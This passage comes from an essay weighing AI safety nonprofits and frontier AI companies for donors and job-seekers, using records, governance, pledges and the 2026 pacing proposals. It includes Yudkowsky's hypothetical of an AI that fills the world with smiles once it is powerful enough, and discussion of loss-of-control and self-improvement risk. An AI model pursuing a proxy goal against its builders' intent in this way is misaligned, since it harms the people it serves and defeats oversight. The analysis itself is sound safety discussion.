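| Papers and books | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters, 3 book editions | 15 papers |
| Citations | 59 for the 22 articles | 1 for all 15 papers |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | about 100 since January 2009 | not counted, but far fewer |
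| Events | 3 academic workshops and symposia | yearly Singularity Summits and several other conferences |
| Visitors | distinguished academics, such as David Chalmers | 27 visiting fellows |
| Revenue | about $711,000 for October 2008 to September 2009 | $426,000 in 2008, $628,000 in 2009 |
| Staff | 2 researchers for half the period | 3 salaried people in 2008 and 2009 |

One paper on cognitive enhancement accounted for 39 of FHI's 59 citations, and a draft of it had been online since 2006. Excluding that paper leaves 20 citations, or 35 if a 2008 report on copying human brains into computers is included. Google Scholar's counts also included self-citations, and papers from 2010 had had little time to be cited. But no reasonable correction closes the gap between 20 and 1.

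Funding doesn't explain the difference in achievement either. Sotala reasoned that an organisation with three times the money should achieve three times as much, but FHI's income was only about 13% higher than the Singularity Institute's in 2009. The FHI figure is a rough estimate by a reader, who added up £231,000 in donations and doubled it because, according to the annual report, donors provided about half of the budget.

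The Singularity Institute's record looked better outside academia. Yudkowsky had written the Sequences, about a million words of online essays on rationality, and Sotala thought they might have more impact than all the papers from both institutes. LessWrong, which opened in 2009, had over a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. Both institutes claimed credit for the site, but Sotala gave it to the Singularity Institute because Yudkowsky had largely created it.

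He found FHI's record much more impressive overall and thought it might be the better place for his money, although it focused less on AI. He also noticed that the Singularity Institute had stopped doing much of the work he had counted. Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences. Ben Goertzel, who had organised two conferences on general AI as the institute's director of research, had left, and the institute had dropped that line of research.

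### What the counts left out

Readers of the comparison disputed much of it. Several people at FHI did not work on risks to humanity's survival, and one former postdoctoral researcher had published on John Locke's answer to a 17th-century puzzle about perception. A donor who cares about AI should discount such papers, including the one on cognitive enhancement that had earned most of the citations. The donor should similarly discount media coverage of both organisations, since reports on the Singularity Summit often focused on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions, and some of FHI's appearances were quotes on side issues.

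Citations may also get too much weight because they are easier to count than people won over. The Singularity Institute's supporters pointed to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and a New York summit that drew nearly a thousand people, including scientists, investors and entrepreneurs. Someone replied that academics can cite a paper and still be taken seriously. Which audience matters more depends on the plan, since fan fiction is a good way to find young mathematicians but a bad way to persuade a computer science professor.

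Some of the entries described activities rather than achievements. The 27 visiting fellows had degrees from places like Harvard and Cambridge, but a reader pointed out that the entry would look the same if they had all done nothing. Lectures and media appearances have the same weakness. Another reader suspected that academics who join an institute often do the work they would have done anyway, adjusted a little to suit its aims. If so, an institute's publication list overstates its counterfactual impact.

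Fundraising costs complicate the comparison of budgets. Suppose two organisations each have $500,000 and make the same visible progress, but one of them must spend $250,000 on raising money. That organisation has made the same progress with half as much money, so another dollar should do twice as much good there if returns are constant and the extra dollar costs nothing to raise. One commenter estimated that salaries took up £180,000 of FHI's £460,000 budget and asked where the rest went. Others suggested university charges, conferences, travel and pension contributions.

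Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's future director, argued that the two groups were complementary. FHI had Oxford's credibility and produced peer-reviewed work, while the Singularity Institute could hire people with unusual backgrounds and try odd projects. Bostrom said much the same a few weeks later and suggested giving to whichever group was about to go under, in remarks that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. The division of labour was real, but a donor with one gift still had to choose. Bostrom's suggestion is a sensible way to choose, and it depends on each group's finances rather than its past output.

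### What GiveWell asked for

GiveWell was considering the Singularity Institute at about the same time. In June 2010 GiveWell described the risks and benefits of AI as enormous but did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors.

When Karnofsky interviewed the staff in February 2011, he told them he saw few impressive achievements, meaning things that many people had attempted and few had managed. He thought that people with the rare insight and ability needed to build a safe AI should be able to turn some of it into results that outsiders would recognise, such as better speech recognition or translation software, though he didn't think the job itself required patents or famous papers. Trying to produce such results would also give the staff a test other than their own intuitions.

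The staff answered that they were trying to publish in academic journals and win more prestigious allies. They had little to show so far, partly because they kept changing direction. For example, Yudkowsky had dropped his programming language, Flare, after deciding that it solved the wrong problem. They were warier of commercial products, since methods useful for building general AI might help somebody build a dangerous AI. Karnofsky accepted that there could be good reasons for the lack of results, but said that as an outsider he would wait to see some. That was fair, because although a group may be right to keep its best work secret, a donor can't tell it apart from a group that has no such work.

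He also asked what the institute would do with more money. It was spending around $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The staff had no immediate plans for more money, though they expected that a full project to build a Friendly AI could eventually cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky took this to mean that they weren't yet asking GiveWell to recommend them to new donors.

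In May 2012 Karnofsky published a much longer criticism on LessWrong. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* (2012) reprints the part about the organisation. He had read a very large share of the institute's writing and never found a clear response to his three basic objections to its view of AI. The only goals he saw it committing to be judged by were still either very basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. The institute wanted to develop a theory of Friendly AI, yet its staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books.

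He was also unimpressed by its endorsements. Thiel and Kurzweil supported the institute, but from hearing them speak, he suspected they disagreed with it. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Tallinn had offered a better example a year earlier. According to Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Moshe Looks, who led Google's work on general AI, had told an Oxford conference that AI developers really should listen to Yudkowsky.

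In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, or 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky thought this showed a major failure in hiring, financial controls or both, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

His most general point was that people judging a nonprofit's prospects tend to compare it with organisations they have heard of, which are mostly the effective ones. He would therefore be extremely wary of a group that seemed generally weak, even if he fully believed in its mission and knew of nobody else pursuing it.

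### Muehlhauser's replies and concessions

Muehlhauser had seen a draft, and Karnofsky quoted his comment that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past organisational competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. In his full reply that July, Muehlhauser also conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague. He said it lacked impressive endorsements and, as far as he knew, had not tried very hard to get them. He thought its leaders had often been pretty irrational about running an organisation, and that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality.

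He reported that two former employees had stolen the money. The institute had won judgments ordering them to repay it all and had recovered several thousand dollars. It had also merged its bank accounts, and at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked them regularly.

In the institute's defence, he also argued that commercial products would be a large distraction and that forecasts about events 30 years away can't give quick feedback. But he admitted that FHI did similarly long-range work and had more to show for it. As evidence of recognition, he said the leading AI textbook discussed the institute's ideas for several pages and left out the older and much larger academic field of machine ethics. He also said that wealth and prizes aren't good tests of rationality, because rational people are only slightly more successful than others of similar talent and means. That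 may be true, but Karnofsky had said he was open to other evidence, and Muehlhauser offered little.

Muehlhauser had a better answer to the complaint about blog posts and popular books. He said a research team would need a few million dollars a year and a supply of gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem. Until recently the institute had neither, so it spent its time building a community that could provide both. Donors could check this explanation by seeing whether the institute turned to research once it had the money and the people. It did so in 2013, after renaming itself MIRI.

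The two men also disagreed about what donors should do in the meantime. Karnofsky recommended putting the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that lets a donor give to charities later. Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to build a new one, because it already had supporters, staff and long experience of explaining an unfamiliar danger. But he agreed that the mission mattered more than the institute. If someone started a more effective group that was just as flexible, he thought the institute should probably close and try to move its donors and best people there.

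### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In September 2016 Karnofsky published an account of three important issues on which he had changed his mind, including the danger from advanced AI. He had assumed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned but hadn't bothered to explain them. He gave up that assumption as he got to know the field, saw how people received *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by FHI's Bostrom, and heard reports from a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. He had changed his mind about the importance of the Singularity Institute's subject, but nothing he had learned showed that the institute had been well run in 2012.

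Karnofsky could therefore continue to think less of the organisation than of the cause. Open Philanthropy, which he then led, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. A year later it committed $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. This was close to what he had asked for in 2011, which was an achievement that impressed a qualified outsider.

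### What became of the two institutes

By 2013 the Singularity Institute had given up or handed over most of what Sotala had listed. It sold the Singularity Summit and its own name to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The new Center for Applied Rationality took over the rationality training. LessWrong, which may have been the institute's most successful project, now belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure and counts towards that group's record.

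MIRI did technical research for about a decade before switching to advocacy. In 2025 it published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing against building superintelligent AI. Its plans for 2026 included a bigger communications team, meetings with policymakers, and research on how governments could enforce a global ban.

FHI remained productive, and *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a respectable subject. But Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money and hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and closed it in April 2024. In 2011 almost everyone had considered the Oxford connection an advantage, and for years it was. The achievement report showed donors what the institute gained from the university, but not how much power the university had over it.

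FHI had the stronger record, but the Singularity Institute has outlived it, which suggests that output is a poor guide to how long an organisation will last. A donor in 2011 could still have been right to choose FHI, since a few more years of Bostrom's work may have been worth more than a decade of most other groups' work.

### Donor comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Donors still publish comparisons like Sotala's, though they seldom count papers. Michael Dickens, who has written about his own giving since 2015, wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) gives great weight to trust. He thinks AI safety groups have often seemed likely to put human survival first, then worked on other things or even increased the risk. He prefers organisations that loudly say misalignment is their priority, and distrusts any that seem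 to seek power.

Dickens also gives MIRI a "stable preference bonus" because it was his second choice in 2015 and a finalist in 2024, so he expects to go on liking it. But MIRI did mathematics in 2015 and advocacy in 2025. Ten years of approval from the same donor is decent evidence that its aims and candour have stayed the same, but much weaker evidence that it is good at its current work. The book is more useful evidence of its current ability. Dickens thought the launch went better than he would have predicted a year before, at perhaps the 75th percentile of his expectations.

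He judged PauseAI US, a protest group, largely by whether protests work in general. In 2024 he gave it his main donation on little more than a guess that they do. In 2025 he reviewed the research and became fairly confident that large peaceful protests help, but he found no good evidence on small ones. He counted it slightly against the group that its own protests had produced no big visible effects by then.

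Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, draws on two rounds of advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants. He gives each group a confidence level and estimates how much more money it could use (under about $250,000, up to about $2 million, or more). Lightcone is his first choice, although he discloses long-standing ties to the people who run it. He says he did not have time to investigate every promising application seriously and had to rely on rules of thumb. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that he had no time to update the list a year later.

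*‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* attempted a more systematic comparison but got less far. A writer at Manifund spent about 20 hours on it, trying to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for health charities. The writer separated groups that build checks on AI development from those that make the systems themselves safer, then found six working on superintelligence safety and publicly seeking donations, but couldn't rank them. Large funders' judgements didn't help much, because the funders rarely explained why they had turned a group down.

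*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) replaces the record with a prediction. An AI forecaster took 18 open funding proposals and estimated the chance that, by the end of 2028, outsiders would take some costly public action based on the group's new work, with and without the donor's grant. Citations in passing and attention on social media did not count. The writer works for FutureSearch, the company that makes the forecaster. Six of the results were:

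| Group | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Full request | Chance without the grant | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Palisade Research | US government publications or congressional hearings cite its new findings twice | $1.13 million | 40% | 59% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
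| AI Futures Project | Two official government settings use its new materials | $456,000 | 43% | 52% |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its public letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official government proceedings cite journalism it supports | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

Tarbell is the most likely to succeed, but a grant barely changes its chances. A grant to AI Safety Camp raises its chance of success by about a third as many percentage points as one to ControlAI, for a twentieth of the money. That doesn't make AI Safety Camp the better choice, because some outcomes are more valuable than others and some are much easier to reach. The forecaster also didn't contact the applicants. The writer warns that the forecaster gives little attention to red flags that hardly affect the outcome, so a theft like the one in 2009 might not have changed the forecast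 much.

According to all these comparisons, a donor should find out whether a group can use more money and whether its plan fits the donor's view of the danger. The comparisons also rely heavily on what the groups publish about themselves. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, acknowledges that most of the organisations wrote their own summaries and that nobody has independently verified them.

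They disagree about how much to reward past success. The forecasts measure only what the next grant would change. Mowshowitz thinks donors shouldn't decide purely on that basis, because it rewards groups that put their best projects in danger and penalises those that protect them. He would give people who have done exceptional work more freedom and money than their next project alone would justify. He has a point about incentives, but one small donor can't do much to change them. A large funder has more reason to follow his advice, because groups can see its habits and plan around them.

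They also disagree about research and advocacy. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that political groups badly need donations and research groups don't, even though American donors who switch lose a tax deduction. Gates thinks grassroots groups may be the most underfunded, given how little time is left to slow AI down. Mowshowitz values work that influences governments and AI companies, but still sees a strong case for unconventional technical research. A longer list of achievements can't settle this, because they disagree about which achievements would help.

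Comparisons also go out of date. In 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, needed no money at the time. By July 2026 its request was among the 18 proposals.

### When the strategy, the staff or the field has changed

A record is most useful when the same people plan to do more of the same work. Suppose half of a group's past projects succeeded, while a tenth of comparable projects elsewhere did. If w is the weight that the group's own past deserves, a reasonable estimate for its next project is

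w × 50% + (1 − w) × 10%

With the same staff and methods, w might be 0.9 and the estimate 46%. After a change of leaders and strategy, w might be 0.2 and the estimate 18%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a formula for w, but the calculation shows why a famous history can be weak evidence after a reorganisation. The same is true of a bad record. The 2009 theft was good evidence about the Singularity Institute's controls at the time, but much weaker evidence after new managers replaced those controls.

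Some of an organisation's strengths predict its later work better than others. The Singularity Institute's citation count did not predict its work on logical induction. Its success with popular writing, which Sotala found hard to measure, was a better guide to what it does now, since MIRI's biggest project in 2025 was a book for the general public. FHI's record was also a good guide, as Bostrom went on to produce more influential scholarship.

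A change in the field can lower the value of an achievement even if the organisation could easily repeat it. Oxford's name was valuable in 2011 because few respected institutions took AI risk seriously. Now governments run their own AI safety institutes, so another academic endorsement adds less.

New and fast-growing organisations have the least useful records. Resolution had almost no record when it won its grant, so Coefficient Giving had to judge its founders and its plan. Anthropic has more than 60 times as many employees as at the start of 2023. A researcher who wants to join because of a safety paper from that period should find out whether the people who wrote it still work there and still choose what to study.

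## Whether the larger group wants the same outcome

A larger group's staff, money and computing power make it more likely to get the outcome it wants. If that outcome would be as good as the one the small project is aiming for, a person can either help the larger group or leave the problem to it and work on something else. If it would be a disaster, the larger group's resources are a reason to support the small project.

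In the contest between a group of 10 and a group of 1,000, an eleventh person raised the small group's chance of winning by 0.00098, all of it at the rival's expense. Let the small group's victory be worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and the rival's victory v. Joining the small group then adds

0.00098 × (1 − v)

| Value of the rival's victory (v) | What the newcomer adds, in millionths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 980 |
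| 0.5 | 490 |
| 0.9 | 98 |
| 0.99 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 |

If the larger group's victory would be 90% as good as the smaller group's (v = 0.9), a newcomer to the smaller group adds a tenth of what they would add if the larger group's victory meant catastrophe. If the larger group's victory would be better than the smaller group's (v above 1), joining the smaller group does harm. This can happen when the project a person favours is less competent than its rival.

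Competence affects v as much as intentions do. If the only possible outcomes are a safe AI and a catastrophe, v is the rival's chance of building a safe AI divided by the small group's. If the rival's chance is 72% and the small group's is 80%, v is 0.9, even if both want the same outcome. A well-meaning rival that rushes can have a lower v than a selfish rival that is careful.

Nobody knows v, but an average over its possible values is enough to estimate the gain, because the gain is proportional to 1 − v. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is an 80% chance that v is 0.95 and a 20% chance that it is 0. The average is 0.76, so the multiplier (1 − v) is 0.24, nearly five times the 0.05 it would be if they were sure that v was 0.95. A modest chance that a rival would be disastrous therefore affects the answer far more than small differences between good rivals.

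A small group can also try to raise v. The rival wins 99% of the time, so a safety method that raised v by 0.0001 would raise the expected value by about 0.0001. At v = 0.9, the eleventh person adds the same amount by helping the small group win. A tiny group facing a huge rival should therefore usually try to make the rival's AI safer rather than beat it, as long as the rival will use the group's work.

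### Build the system or publish for others

MIRI and its critics argued about that last condition at an October 27, 2013 meeting that Karnofsky had called. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI. The other participants were Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there. In the edited transcript (MIRI, 2014), Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly plan to build its own Friendly AI or to publish results for anyone to use.

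Yudkowsky thought civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He never had much hope of approaching some random project 30 years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He thought the AI could come from somewhere other than "MIRI's basement", but its builders would need to have been far more concerned about safety, from the start, than anyone then working on AI.

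So he did not object to larger groups as such. He said that if the US National Security Agency turned out to have a secret Friendly AI project well ahead of MIRI's, he would conclude he had been wrong to think nobody else was working on the problem. In the terms used here, he gave unconcerned projects a low v but could have given a high one to a concerned project of any size.

His technical reason was that safety depends on the whole design. He was willing to put a well-understood vision system from Google into a Friendly AI, because it would supply beliefs about the world without making decisions. But he doubted that anyone could add safe goals to a finished system built without them. He guessed that specifying how the AI should work out what to value was 10% of the job, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI rigorously enough for those values to survive as it rewrote itself.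 A paper about that specification would be of little use to a project that had skipped the rest of the work.

He gave the example of an AI that at first can produce smiles only by making people happy. Its programmers watch it succeed 10,000 times. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and fills the world with smiling faces, without making anyone happier. The earlier successes were no evidence of what it would do then, because its options had changed.

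Amodei and Steinhardt found the example implausible because they thought an AI with such a crude goal would break down long before it became dangerous. Amodei suggested that being safe and working properly might be correlated. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can work without being safe, even though a safe AI has to work. This is logically correct, but it leaves open how often a working AI would be unsafe.

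Steinhardt also disagreed that safety had to come first. He thought that the more technical safety research people have done, the later a project can add the results. In his view, building safety in from the beginning needs the least research but much more persuasion. If he was right, published research has some value even when the eventual builder starts out unconcerned about safety.

Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He thought it needed a whole academic field, like string theory, and better AI tools than anybody had yet. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Yudkowsky couldn't see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody having learned to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. Muehlhauser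 added, as a reason for secrecy, that people could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build an unsafe AI.

Events have supported Yudkowsky's critics on whether companies would pay attention. Steinhardt predicted that researchers would look for ways to give AI its goals without writing them by hand, because they would need to. Yudkowsky thought nobody was working on the general version of this problem, and expected that still to be true in 30 years. By 2024, better ways of training models on people's judgements had become the largest area of published safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

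Yudkowsky's worry about systems that rewrite themselves has held up better. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted in September that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). A company that says this is concerned about the problem, so Yudkowsky's main reason for a v near zero doesn't apply to it. But the admission is a good reason not to put v near 1.

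### Control, staff and outside grades

In 2013 the larger group was hypothetical, but people can now examine real ones. They need to be careful, because founders have misjudged such groups before. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recounts that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought it more trustworthy than for-profit Google, which then had the leading lab. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly over its commercial emphasis. Both new companies then took on investors and shareholders, so anyone who gives a new group a high v should expect it to change as it grows.

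| Evidence | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation, listed in November 2026 | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Public benefit corporation since October 2025 |
| Who has special control | Before the listing, trustees with no financial stake could elect most directors | Alphabet's founders hold most of the votes | A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors |
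| Future of Life Institute grade, December 2025 | C+ | C | C+ |

The legal forms matter less than they seem to. Members of the public can't sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. OpenAI has the strongest rule on paper. Its 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general requires directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety and security.

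OpenAI's history is also the best reason to doubt that formal governance rules will hold under pressure. Its nonprofit board had full legal control and dismissed Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, investors objected, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's trustees, because a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021 without granting one.

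Safety spending would be a better test, but companies don't publish comparable figures. The 2025 staff counts are a rough substitute, and Anthropic ranks first of these three and OpenAI last. OpenAI did make a spending promise that people could check. In July 2023 it said it would give 20% of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received it. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by Axios. Leike had an inside view and gave up a senior job to say this, so it is stronger evidence than an outsider's complaint, though it describes the OpenAI of 2024.

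The grades in the table come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). No company it graded got better than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it measures openness better than how a company would handle a dangerous model that competitors were about to match. The difference between a C and a C+ is too small to base a career choice on.

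### OpenAI's pledge to assist a competitor

OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a promise that bears directly on v. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

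A company that kept this promise would treat a careful competitor's victory as about as good as its own. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly said that the true mission was for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to be the one that built it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him in its case for keeping the nonprofit in control. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise as one way the company had tried to give itself good incentives. Another was a limit on shareholder returns, which OpenAI gave up when it restructured in 2025.

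*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, doesn't include the pledge. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concludes that the company will no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, since Altman didn't withdraw the charter and it was still on OpenAI's website in June. But working with competitors until a problem is solved is a much smaller commitment than joining one of them.

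Even the original pledge was easy to escape, because OpenAI decides whether another project is value-aligned and close to AGI. When two or three companies are level, each can believe that it will get there first, and then none of them has to assist another. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race, and OpenAI was still competing hard with it. This suggests that the pledge has little effect on what OpenAI does, though it doesn't prove a broken promise, since OpenAI can reply that Anthropic isn't close enough to AGI or isn't careful enough. A person estimating v should therefore give the pledge little weight.

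Changes to OpenAI's mission statement are weaker evidence than the broken promise about computing power, although they attracted more attention. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) linked the removal of the word "safely" to the move to a for-profit structure. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that the 2024 version had shrunk to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But the mission sentence in the 2018 charter didn't include "safely" either, and Altman's 2026 principles still commit the company to making safe systems.

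The other two companies have also gone back on promises or been slow to keep them. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge, on the grounds that stopping alone would do little good while others continued. In 2024 Google and other companies promised governments that they would be open about how they tested their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report until several weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word, but Google said it was meeting its commitments.

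Anthropic's reversal is probably the most important of these for estimating v, because it concerned the situation in which v would matter most. It is also the most open, since the company changed the policy publicly and gave a reason, which may be right. But if a careful company won't stop alone, its v depends partly on how careful its competitors are.

### Conduct under commercial pressure

A company's behavior when caution costs it money is harder to fake than a policy. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Desmarais reports that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on February 28. Google had removed a ban on AI for weapons and surveillance from its principles a year earlier.

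This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up a large customer for a principle. It is weaker evidence about AI catastrophe, because the dispute was about how people use AI, not whether they can control it. Altman also said that OpenAI's contract included limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. And Anthropic may have lost less by refusing than it expected. Some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, and by April investors valued Anthropic at $800 billion, level with OpenAI.

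In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His case for the company depends on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and other companies copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, Anthropic raises its competitors' v as well as its own. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

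The companies' stated aims also differ. In his principles, Altman warns against a few companies controlling superintelligence, and he wants as many people as possible to have powerful AI. Amodei stresses that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power might therefore rank the companies differently from someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, even if they agree on all the facts.

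On this evidence, Anthropic has a somewhat better record than OpenAI on staffing and on making sacrifices for safety. Google DeepMind is the hardest to judge because it has made fewer promises that outsiders can test.

 

These differences affect the choice less than people might expect. Strengthening one company shifts some probability of winning to it from the others, so the benefit is that probability times the gap in v. If Anthropic's v were 0.8 and the other companies' averaged 0.7 (invented figures), shifting 0.1 percentage points to Anthropic would add 0.0001, before counting any effect on the speed of development. A test or method that raised every company's v by 0.0001 would do as much good, without anyone needing to know which company deserved to win. For the researcher with two offers, this favours METR if companies act on its findings, and Anthropic if the gap between the companies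 is wide.

### The pacing proposals of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the leading companies were all saying that AI might be advancing too fast. Nolan (2026) reported in July, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that employees, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow development if necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*). In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must make models more capable at a slower pace, so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

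The companies then proposed different kinds of limits. In his November essay, Amodei asked for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The laws would also limit the speed of self-improvement and of frontier development generally. For the speed limit, he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest.

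On November 30, the day news of Anthropic's wait came out, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Amodei's wait limits how fast AI advances but lets it eventually reach any level, while OpenAI's thresholds would limit the level but let a company move quickly between them.

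A limit on capability needs a measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a 1 in 10 chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. But a company can make a model more capable without improving its prediction of text, for example by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push companies towards that kind of training instead of holding capability down.

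Anthropic and OpenAI both intend to keep building AI, and both want rules that bind their competitors. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Neither company has said what evidence would make it stop, so outsiders can't yet check either statement.

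Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, whereas the period Amodei recommended for everyone would give 360 to 540 days. Karpf objects that the industry should not police itself, least of all under the direction of the leading company. A general slowdown could protect a leader's position, but the 14-day wait and the training delay bind only Anthropic, so they are better evidence of its intentions than its proposals for everyone else are.

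They are also small enough that a company can accept them and still compete as hard as before. Anthropic has said it may lengthen the wait, and will extend the training delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. Outsiders will be able to see whether it does either, and whether OpenAI accepts a limit before its competitors do.

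## Whether joining makes a dangerous race worse

A person who joins a careful company may help it build powerful AI sooner, even if they only do safety research. Their methods can make a model more useful, so it earns more money, which the company can spend on computing power. Competitors then speed up so as not to fall behind. This leaves less time for everyone else working on the same dangers, including the small project the person turned down.

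*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model by Carlsmith to explain why the lost time matters. In the model, a developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range is the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as its safety range stays ahead of its capability frontier. If a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI before something more dangerous replaces it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would draw money and people away from safety research and encourage secrecy.

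How much harm joining does depends on the job. Someone who makes training more efficient speeds up development directly, while someone who tests models for dangerous abilities may hardly affect its pace.

### Joe Rogero's case against joining

In 2025 Joe Rogero, who writes about AI risk, published his answer to the software engineers who kept asking him whether they should work at a frontier AI company. He always says no, because he thinks these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer and that none of them is on track to make such AI safe.

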